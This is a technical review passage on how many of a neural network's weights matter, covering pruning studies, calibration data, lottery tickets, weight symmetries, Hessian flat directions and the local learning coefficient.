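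Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights carry knowledge needed for difficult tasks. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, they changed the number of options in multiple-choice questions, the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the amount of supporting text. Removing the smallest weights hurt performance more on harder versions. The chat model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights with no drop in accuracy on exam questions when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none.

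This pattern has another possible explanation. A model probably answers hard questions by narrower margins, so any disturbance to its weights would change those answers first, even if the deleted weights had no special connection to hard questions. Yin and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation, because rounding the weights also disturbs a model but didn't produce the same steady pattern. However, rounding and deletion disturb a model in different ways, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

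Yin and colleagues' experiments on relearning are more direct. They deleted the small weights of RoBERTa, an older language model, and let them grow back during fine-tuning on a new task. This model did worse than one whose small weights stayed frozen at their original values, so the small weights must have held something useful beyond giving the model more numbers to adjust. Yin and colleagues call the loss irreversible, but they showed only that it was not reversed by fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the original training.

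### Examples that pruned classifiers get wrong

Another approach is to find the individual examples on which pruning changes the answer. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, did this for text classifiers in 9,840 training runs. For each setting, they trained 30 networks from different random starting points and compared their majority answer with that of 30 unpruned networks. This keeps the quirks of any single network from dominating the result.

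In one test, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another. With the pruning method that preserved accuracy best overall, its majority answer changed on 5% of examples at 50% sparsity and on 13% at 90%. Across the datasets, the affected examples tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. They came from common categories as well as rare ones, so an unusual input can have a common label.

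The method comes from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, who applied it to image classifiers. These are their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
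| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The last row serves as a baseline because rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network. Even so, about 2,000 majority answers changed, probably because the vote on those images was close and a new set of 30 networks tipped it the other way. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would also pass Hooker and colleagues' significance test by chance. Against these baselines, the experiment detected little selective damage from removing 30% of the weights. Removing 90% clearly did selective damage. It changed about 3,000 more answers than rounding did, and 637 classes fared significantly better or worse than the overall drop in accuracy would predict.

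The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. In a separate dataset of celebrity faces, the affected photographs disproportionately showed less common attributes.

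In these experiments, sparser networks handled unusual images less well, which suggests that the full network uses some of its weights for those images. The experiments don't show what any particular deleted weight did, because Hooker and colleagues removed weights gradually during training, which gave the remaining weights time to adapt.

### The calibration text decides what counts as unneeded

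To methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT, a weight that the calibration text never exercises looks dispensable. Suppose a weight's input has a typical size of 10 when the model reads computer code and 0.1 when it reads ordinary prose. In a sample of pure prose, the input's root-mean-square size, which determines the weight's Wanda score, is 0.1. If a quarter of the sample is code, it becomes

√(0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 10²) ≈ 5.

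The score rises fiftyfold, although the weight itself is the same.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, measured how much this matters by pruning two models to 60% sparsity using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, changing only the source of the passages. The table gives the pruned model's scores as a percentage of the original's. C4 is a standard collection of web pages, MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the balanced sample draws equally on general text, common sense, code and mathematics.

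| Model and method | Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | C4 | 63.9 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | MetaMath | 54.8 | 89.3 | 34.5 | 52.9 |
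| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | balanced | 63.4 | 88.9 | 46.1 | 47.7 |

SparseGPT destroyed almost all of Llama's ability to write code when it used web pages as the calibration text. Common-sense scores hardly depend on the calibration text, so a researcher who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

The Wanda rows are better evidence about the weights themselves, because Wanda, unlike SparseGPT, does not adjust the weights it keeps. In Qwen, Wanda deleted the same number of weights each time, and changing only which weights it deleted moved the code score from 8.7 to 46.1. Many of the weights that looked unneeded on web pages were therefore important for code.

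Even a well-chosen sample contains few examples of anything rare. Xu and colleagues' passages contain about 262,000 tokens in all, so something that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear two or three times, and something that occurs once in a million would probably not appear.

Matching the calibration text to the intended use often helps. Lucas and colleagues improved pruned reasoning models significantly by adding the models' own reasoning to the calibration text. Matching the language is less reliable. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) reports that calibrating in the target language helps preserve perplexity in that language, but not necessarily task performance.

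### When removing weights helps

Some weights make a network perform worse. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the labels in image datasets with random wrong ones. They trained networks on these datasets, then repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained. For one network, pruning to the best sparsity improved performance on new images by 5.2% when 15% of the training labels were wrong, by 16.1% when 30% were, and by 34.6% when 60% were.

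The unpruned network had learned the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabeled images. After pruning, that gap was 1.38 to 2.97, so the network had largely stopped reproducing the wrong labels. Weights that memorize a wrong label affect the output on that training image but are useless or harmful elsewhere. The average training loss does not show whether a weight stores a wrong label or a rare but correct fact.

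A network can score better after pruning because of the extra training it received, not because the deleted weights were harmful. When Jin and colleagues used the original labels, a network given the same extra training without pruning did as well on new images as networks pruned to as little as about 1% of their weights. Extra training may also explain why test error fell in Hassibi and Stork's pronunciation network, which was retrained after pruning. When Jin and colleagues used wrong labels, however, making the network narrower had a similar effect to pruning, which suggests that having fewer weights matters in that case.

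Arora, Irto and colleagues, in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, trained networks with between 45,000 and 8.8 million weights on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels scrambled. After pruning and retraining, the networks all performed best with between about 5,000 and 17,000 weights. In one network, pruning cut the test error from 17.6% to 5.9%. In the largest, the error rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.7%, so pruning did not always help, even with wrong labels.

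The best pruned networks were also less overconfident than the full ones. Pruning without retraining can have the opposite effect. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that the more attention layers were removed from Mistral and Llama models, the less their confidence matched their accuracy, sometimes while accuracy stayed about the same. In Qwen, the match improved on sentiment-analysis tests.

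### Telling rarely used weights from unused ones

If deleting one weight raises the loss by 2 nats on only one input in 100,000, and deleting another raises it by 0.00002 nats on every input, the two deletions have the same average effect. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to delete each weight while leaving the others unchanged, record the change in loss on every input, and look at the largest changes instead of the mean.

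The set of inputs must be large and varied. A test needs about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including a one-in-100,000 input at least once. No test can prove that a weight is never used. A weight that has no effect on any of a million inputs might still matter on up to about three in a million, or more often on a different kind of text.

The test also needs a control for fragile answers. The researcher could disturb other weights until the average KL divergence matches that caused by the deletion, and see which answers change. If the same answers change whichever weights are disturbed, those answers were probably already close to changing. If deleting a particular group of weights damages the answers to a distinctive set of inputs, and restoring the group repairs them, the model was using that group for those inputs. Weights that seem unused may be backups, so the researcher would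 have to delete them together with the parts they might replace.

Deleting each weight separately would be far too slow, because a model with 7 billion weights and 300,000 inputs would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ runs. A faster first step is to use the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, g. At the end of training, g is close to zero on average but usually not on a single input, and one backward pass computes it for every weight. The product −g·w estimates how much deleting a weight w would change the loss on that input. The estimate is rough for large effects, but 300,000 passes could produce a list of inputs on which each weight seems to matter most, and the researcher could then test a sample of those weights by deleting them.

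## What lottery tickets show about the weights that are left out

Deleting weights from a trained network tests whether the network needs them to keep working. Testing whether it needed them to learn requires training a smaller network from the beginning. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that a small part of a network can often learn the task alone if it starts from the right values. This result doesn't show that the rest of the network did nothing.

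### The procedure and its first results

Frankle and Carbin start with a network whose weights have random values, save a copy of those values, and repeat four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer (10% in the last layer).
3. Reset every surviving weight to its original random value.
4. Return to step 1, holding the deleted weights at zero.

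The mask has a one for each weight that survives and a zero for each weight that is removed. Frankle and Carbin call the surviving subnetwork a winning ticket if it matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from the values it had before training.

The smallest network tested had 266,000 weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Seven rounds of pruning left 21.1% of the weights, or about 56,000. This subnetwork reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network did, and it was more accurate. Accuracy peaked when 13.5% of the weights remained, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights.

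The starting values mattered as much as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the 21% mask but drew new random values, the subnetwork took 2.51 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

### A hypothesis about existence, a conjecture about training

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original initial weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training iterations. Researchers can confirm this for a particular network by finding such a subnetwork.

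Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that ordinary training works by finding and training a subset of well-initialized weights, though they describe this as untested. If so, large networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets.

Only the conjecture implies anything about what the other weights do in the full network. If it is true, those weights may do almost nothing. If only the hypothesis is true, the full network may use all its weights to reach a solution that the ticket reaches differently.

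Frankle and Carbin found that a winning ticket's weights move further during training than other weights do. Their selection procedure could produce this result by itself, whether or not the conjecture is true, because it keeps the weights that end up large, and a weight that starts small can end up large only by moving.

### Why larger networks need a later starting point

The original procedure failed on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that on the image classifier ResNet-50, the subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size.

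The remedy is rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values shortly after training began. Rewinding to 5.5% of the way through training was enough for ResNet-50, compared with 0.8% for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for VGG-16, two smaller classifiers. This weakens the claim, because the starting values are no longer random and already reflect some of the training data.

To explain why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. The copies ended with different weights, W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two,

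W(α) = α·W₁ + (1 − α)·W₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies are linearly mode connected, meaning both ended training in the same low-error region.

Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. Take a network with two neurons that computes

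|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The neurons' input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same. Halfway between these two networks, both input weights are zero, so the output is always zero.

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of larger networks before any training, then trained each copy on the examples in a different order. The error on the straight line between the two copies' trained weights rose to the level of random guessing, because the order of the examples had determined which solution each copy reached. When they made the copies after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or 20% for ResNet-50, both copies reached the same region.

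At the highest sparsities studied, subnetworks matched the full network only if they passed this test themselves, and they began to do both at about the same point in training. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern between rounds of pruning. At higher sparsities, there was no barrier between one round's solution and the next as long as both matched the full network, but a barrier appeared when matching failed. A likely explanation is that a mask suits one region of solutions, and that rewinding works because, after some early training, the subnetwork reliably returns to that region.

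Frankle and colleagues also compared the pruned subnetworks with random ones at many sizes, counting a subnetwork as matching if it lost less than 0.2 points of accuracy:

| Network | Total weights | Random subnetworks also match | Only subnetworks found by pruning match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | above 80% kept | 13.4% to 80% kept | below 13.4% kept |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | above 16.8% kept | 1.2% to 16.8% kept | below 1.2% kept |

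Both networks learned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. VGG-16 could lose a much larger share of its weights, but its smallest matching subnetwork still had about 180,000 weights, compared with 37,000 for ResNet-20. The percentage of weights that can be removed therefore depends heavily on how many the network had to begin with.

### What the signs and zeros contribute

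In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of a ticket's starting values matter. They replaced the surviving weights' starting values with new random ones, with one another's values, or with a single constant size for each layer. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket when the signs were random, but did much better when each weight kept its original sign. With the original signs, the constant-size version did as well as the original ticket.

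The performance of these small image classifiers therefore depended heavily on the signs of the starting values and little on their sizes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weights are hard to move through zero during training. This fits Sakai and Ichikawa's finding that most weights in a language model kept their initial sign.

Setting the pruned weights to zero also contributes to a subnetwork's performance. When Zhou and colleagues froze these weights at their original random values instead, the subnetworks usually did worse. Their explanation is that pruning removes weights that end up small, and many of these were moving toward zero during training. If training takes a weight from 0.3 to 0.01, setting it to zero puts it close to its trained value.

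"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" tested whether setting deleted weights to zero helps because training was already moving them toward zero. It froze a deleted weight at zero only if training had moved it closer to zero, and otherwise froze it at the value it had before training. These networks did about as well as the original tickets when few weights were deleted and better when many were. Choosing the right weights to delete therefore carries over part of what the full network learned.

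A mask can make an untrained network fairly accurate. A network with random weights gets about 10% of MNIST digits right by chance. Applying a mask from the trained network raised this to nearly 40%, even though the remaining weights kept their random starting values. Keeping only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to 80%, and also giving all the remaining weights in a layer the same magnitude raised it to 86%.

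### Accurate subnetworks in untrained networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained the mask directly and left the weights unchanged. Their method gives every weight an adjustable score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. A weight's score rises when its contribution would push the next neuron in the direction that lowers the loss. The method also updates the scores of unused weights, so they can return to the subnetwork later.

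Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights. In one experiment, all the weights in a layer had the same size and a random sign. Keeping 30% of the network's weights, without changing their values, produced a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly. A conventionally trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. Selecting among random weights was less accurate than training all of them, which brings the full Wide ResNet-50 to 78.1%.

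In this case, putting the omitted weights back would hurt performance, because the full network is untrained and its outputs are random. On CIFAR-10, the method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights are kept.

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without any training. Mathematicians have proved versions of it, some by an argument about sums of random numbers. Suppose a target network needs a connection with weight 0.42, and the random network has five parallel paths with strengths 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.12 and 0.56. Keeping only the first two gives exactly 0.42. If the target were −0.14, keeping only the second and third would match it. Five paths give 32 combinations and twenty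 give about a million, so a modest number of spare paths can closely approximate almost any weight in the range. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) covers the hypothesis for the attention heads of language models.

Weights that look statistically random are not necessarily ones the network can do without. The individual weights in Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetwork still have their random initial values, yet together they classify images well because of how they were selected.

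### Why tickets are hard to find before training

Finding a ticket by Frankle and Carbin's method requires training 15 times or more, so it takes far more computation than training the full network once. If researchers could find tickets before training, they could train only the small network. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) reviews attempts to do this and reports that the best-known methods barely outperform random pruning. The same methods can remove many weights without loss of accuracy when applied after training, so pruning before training seems to lack something that training provides.

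Kumar and colleagues argue that the missing ingredient is information about the data, which the mask itself stores. They define an effective parameter count that is, up to logarithmic factors,

p_eff = (number of surviving weights) + (information the mask carries about the training data).

The second term can be large. In a network with a million weights, a mask that keeps 5% leaves only 50,000 weights, but the choice of which weights to keep can encode up to about 286,000 bits. In Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetworks, everything learned from the data is in the mask.

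Their theorem concerns networks that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow, which they argue is common in practice. For such a network, the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input must be at least roughly

ε · √(n·d / p_eff),

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, and ε measures how far the training error falls below the noise level. If p_eff is 100 times smaller, this minimum is 10 times higher. A mask chosen without the data adds nothing to p_eff, so a very sparse network with such a mask can fit the data only by being very sensitive to small changes in the input. A ticket found by repeated training can have the same number of weights and a much higher p_eff.

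This would explain how tickets can exist and still take a lot of computation to find, but the argument has two gaps. The theorem limits how smooth a network can be, and smoothness is only indirectly related to accuracy on new data. Kumar and colleagues also assume that masks found by repeated training carry a lot of information. Their experiments support this, but they could only approximate the amount of information.

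If the positions of a lottery ticket's zeros are learned too, counting only the surviving weights underestimates how much the ticket has learned. A ticket with 5% of the weights would then contain more than 5% of what the full network learned.

### How far tickets overlap

If every ticket from a given network consisted of roughly the same weights, it would be reasonable to call those weights the important ones. Grosse and Backes (2020) tested whether this is so for small image classifiers in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* They ran the whole procedure five times from each of five sets of random starting values, letting the order of the training examples and other random details vary.

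Tickets from the same starting values overlapped barely more than chance would predict. For tickets that kept a tenth of the weights in a CIFAR-10 network, the overlap expected by chance was about 5%, and the actual overlaps in the third and fourth layers were close to that.

Grosse and Backes also found no sign of a group of weights that every run discards. When each ticket kept half the weights, 2% to 3% of the weights were missing from all five tickets. Random selection would leave 3.1%, or 1 in 32, missing from all five.

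This counts against the idea that the random starting values determine one special subset for training to find. It is compatible with a looser version of the conjecture, in which the network contains many good subsets and chance events in training favor one of them.

This evidence is limited, partly because many of the smallest subnetworks were less accurate than the full network and so were not true winning tickets. The half-size ones did well, but a random subnetwork of that size may too, as it does for VGG-16. When Grosse and Backes fixed some of the randomness in training, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets.

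Two tickets can also share few weights because they contain similar neurons in a different order. Grosse and Backes reject this explanation because no two of their tickets gave identical outputs. That rules out exact reorderings, but approximate reorderings would also give slightly different outputs.

A ticket's mask normally works poorly on a network with new starting values. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a full network from each set of starting values, matched neurons that responded similarly to the same images, and rearranged the mask accordingly. The rearranged mask gave consistently better accuracy than the original, though the pruned network still had to start from weights saved a little way into training. Some of the apparent difference between tickets from different starting values is therefore a difference in the order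 of the neurons.

The pruning method also affects the mask. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) compares methods on networks with the same starting values and finds the most similar masks between methods that score weights in closely related ways.

### Tickets in language models

Recent work on language models has found many interchangeable subsets of weights for one stage of training. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and trained them further on mathematics and sorting problems. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check, and allowed only a random 1% of the weights to change in each run.

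Training only a random subset of the weights matched or beat training all of them for nearly all of the 20 subsets tested. The subsets overlapped about as much as chance predicts. Two random 1% subsets share 0.01% of all the weights and together cover 1.99%, so they share about 0.5% of the weights they cover. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

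Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that this kind of training needs to change the model in only a few independent ways, which they estimate at about 44 for the smaller model on the sorting task. If each change can be made through many different weights, almost any random subset will contain enough weights to make it. They also cite earlier work in which random subsets failed on image tasks, so the result may not extend to learning a task from scratch.

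These subsets are tickets in a much weaker sense than Frankle and Carbin's, because the other 99% of the weights stayed at their pretrained values and took part in every calculation. The experiment shows that a small change can be stored in many different subsets of the weights, but it gives no reason to think that the frozen weights could be deleted.

### What the full network does with the other weights

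A lottery ticket shows that a small network can learn a task, but the full network may still use the weights left out of the ticket. In the earlier example min(1, a + b), a network with only path a could learn the right answer, yet the full network runs both paths.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, tested this directly in a small network that evaluates logical formulas. They chose this task because they could read from the weights which neurons detect which parts of a formula. In the run they describe in detail, the ticket's mask kept the largest 25% of the weights:

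| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full trained network | 0.978 |
| Ticket's weights at their trained values | 0.725 |
| Ticket's weights at their starting values | 0.856 |
| Ticket's weights after retraining | 0.963 |

The drop in accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725 shows that the trained network relied on the other 75% of its weights. The retrained ticket recovered most of the accuracy in a different way, often using a different neuron to detect the same part of a formula. A description of how the ticket works would be wrong about the full network, even though the two are almost equally accurate.

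The same thing happens in larger networks once enough weights have been pruned. Paul and colleagues found that in early rounds of pruning, deleting the smallest weights left the network in the same low-error region even before retraining. In later rounds, deletion pushed the network out of that region, and retraining brought it back. The weights deleted early were therefore close to irrelevant on average, but those deleted later were still contributing when removed.

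Evidence suggests that tickets and full networks reach related solutions. Adnan and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a ticket largely relearns the solution its mask came from. They also found a low barrier between the full network and its ticket after correcting for the weakened signals that result from averaging two networks. Without that correction, Paul and colleagues had in some cases found barriers between the full network and the sparsest tickets.

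Even a path with no barrier does not make the omitted weights irrelevant, because the surviving weights change along it too.

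## How far weights can be changed: flat directions and precision

How far a network's weights can change is a separate question from how many can be removed. Along a path without an error barrier, the weights can change considerably without harming performance, even if the network can lose few of them.

### Changes that alter nothing

Some changes to the weights provably leave every output the same. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each attention head has a value matrix V, which turns the 768 numbers at a position into 64, and an output matrix O, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. Between the two, the head only takes a weighted average over positions. Its result therefore depends on the product OV, and not on either matrix separately. For any 64 × 64 matrix S that has an inverse,

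(O·S⁻¹)(S·V) = O·V,

so V can absorb S, and O can absorb its inverse, without any effect on what the model computes.

Each entry of S gives one free direction of this kind, for a total of 64² = 4,096. The two matrices together hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, so the free share is about 4.2%. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) proves that the share in a standard layer with H heads is 1/(2H), which is 1/24 for GPT-2's 12 heads.

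The query and key matrices, which determine the weights in the head's average, have the same freedom in GPT-2. Most recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. S then cancels out only if it is compatible with all those rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates, or 64 free directions instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between the value and output matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that attention with rotary encoding has no other exact symmetries apart from reordering the heads.

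A network can have a free direction even if none of its weights can be deleted. For example, if a network computes o·v·x with o = 2 and v = 3, only the product, 6, affects the output. Setting o = 1 and v = 6 would give the same output, so one of the two directions is free, but setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. Morrow's proof likewise gives the number of surplus parameters without identifying which weights are surplus.

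We can use the freedom to set some weights to zero by changing the others. If S is the inverse of the matrix formed by V's first 64 columns, the first 64 columns of S·V form the identity matrix. This sets 4,032 weights to zero, but nearly every other number in V and O has to change to compensate, and choosing a different 64 columns would put the zeros elsewhere.

A few parameters are useless on their own. Many models add a list of constants, called a bias, to the attention keys. Without rotary encoding, a key bias shifts all the scores in one average by the same amount. Morrow shows that this has no effect, because the averaging depends only on the differences between scores. A GPT-2 layer has 768 of these key-bias constants, compared with about 2.4 million numbers in its attention matrices.

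Symmetries also make the size of a weight partly arbitrary. In the type of neuron that Llama models use, multiplying one set of incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that such rescalings can change how the parts of a network rank by gradient size. They can also change which weights are smallest, and so which ones magnitude pruning would delete. The curvature-based score ½·h·w² stays the same, because when w² rises by a factor of 100, h falls by the same factor.

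Exact symmetries are too few to explain the pruning results. Morrow estimates that they leave about 90% of the parameters in typical attention layers meaningful, while lottery-ticket experiments suggest the figure is closer to 10% or 20%. Most of the redundancy must come from weight changes that have a small effect rather than none.

### Nearly flat directions

If a network is at a minimum of its loss, a small change to its weights raises the loss by about

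ΔL ≈ ½·δᵀHδ,

where δ lists the change to each weight and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies the changes to each pair of weights by the Hessian's entry for that pair, and adds up the results.

Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, that do not interact with one another. The curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are h₁, h₂ and so on, and the weights move a distance c₁ along the first direction, c₂ along the next, and so on, then

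ΔL ≈ ½·(h₁c₁² + h₂c₂² + …).

In the earlier example x + 5x − 5x, the weights are 1, 5 and −5. If x is 1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, every entry of the 3 × 3 Hessian is 1, and the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. Any change that keeps the sum of the weights at 1 leaves the output unchanged. Two of the three independent directions are therefore perfectly flat, although deleting any single weight changes the output.

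Trained networks typically have a few steep directions and very many nearly flat ones. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains this pattern as the remnant of a nearby, highly symmetric configuration in which many eigenvalues are exactly zero or exactly equal. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that a ten-class classifier had eight eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6, while the median of the rest was 0.0134. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by about 4, and moving them as far along a typical flat direction would raise it by 0.00007.

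Many nearly flat directions can together matter more than a few steep ones. If a network had ten million directions with a curvature of 0.0134, their curvatures would add up to 134,000, while those of the eight steep directions in *Hessian Surgery* add up to less than 6,700. A change spread evenly over all directions would then do nearly all its damage through the flat ones.

A further difficulty is that language models are usually not at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian for an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, using a sample of Wikipedia text. Some were large and negative, so the loss curves downward in those directions. The estimate is rough because it used only ten steps of an iterative method, but it suggests that changing the model's weights could considerably improve its predictions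 on that text.

The Fisher information matrix avoids this difficulty. It is the Hessian of the KL divergence from the network's own original predictions. That divergence is lowest when nothing has changed, so the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the same approximation to score single connections.)

### Why counting small eigenvalues fails

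*HessFormer* (2025), which presents software for computing Hessians of very large models, describes clusters of near-zero eigenvalues as a sign of flat directions and opportunities for compression. A natural extension would be to treat the number of eigenvalues below some threshold as the number of unneeded parameters.

But Hessian eigenvalues describe only small changes. Suppose the loss is w₁²·w₂⁴ and both weights are zero. Every second derivative is then zero, so counting eigenvalues would classify both weights as irrelevant. Changing either weight alone, by any amount, leaves the loss at zero, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1. The Hessian misses this interaction for much the same reason that single ablations miss a redundant pair.

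Deleting a weight is also a large change compared with the region where the approximation holds. A flat direction normally combines many weights, so deleting just one of them moves the network along steep directions too.

The threshold has no natural value, partly because rescaling changes the eigenvalues. When a neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink to match, the curvature for the incoming weights becomes 100 times smaller. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have very different numbers of eigenvalues below 0.01.

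### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions. It replaces the count of eigenvalues with a measure of volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε approaches zero,

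V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε).) If the data determine all d weights independently, λ is d/2, so 2λ can be read as an effective number of weights.

| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) shrinks like | λ | Effective number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | 2 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
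| w₁²·w₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last row is the example where the Hessian failed: counting its nonzero eigenvalues gives zero effective weights, while the learning coefficient gives half an effective weight. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so rescaling a neuron does not affect it. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a related effective parameter count and sets the goal of rewriting a network until that count equals its actual number of parameters.

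Exact values of λ are available only for simple networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives some for a toy network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, so λ would be 9 if all 18 parameters mattered independently. For a solution that represents all six inputs, λ is 8.5, because rotating the two-number representation doesn't change the output. For a solution that represents only five, λ is 7, because the three parameters belonging to the sixth input are also free. The effective share of the parameters is therefore 17/18 (94%) in the first case and 14/18 (78%) in the second.

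For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander around their trained values, w*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back toward w*, and adds random noise. If the process runs long enough, it visits each weight setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½·γ·‖w − w*‖²).

Here L(w) is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the process avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near its starting point. The estimate is

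λ̂ = nβ·(average loss while wandering − loss at w*).

In a steep direction, the noise raises the loss by about 1/(2nβ) on average, no matter how steep it is. Each steep direction therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, and a perfectly flat one adds nothing.

This procedure is accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights that contain only matrix multiplications, where the true values are known. The estimates can't be checked this way for ordinary networks, whose true values aren't known, but they can still be useful for comparison. For example, when Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, its estimated λ fell and its accuracy on new images rose.

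In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the method to Pythia, a family of language models. For models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, their estimates of λ were only in the hundreds. Taken literally, a λ of 500 in the largest model would mean 1,000 effective weights, or about 0.000014% of the total. Urdshals and colleagues list these values as unrealistic.

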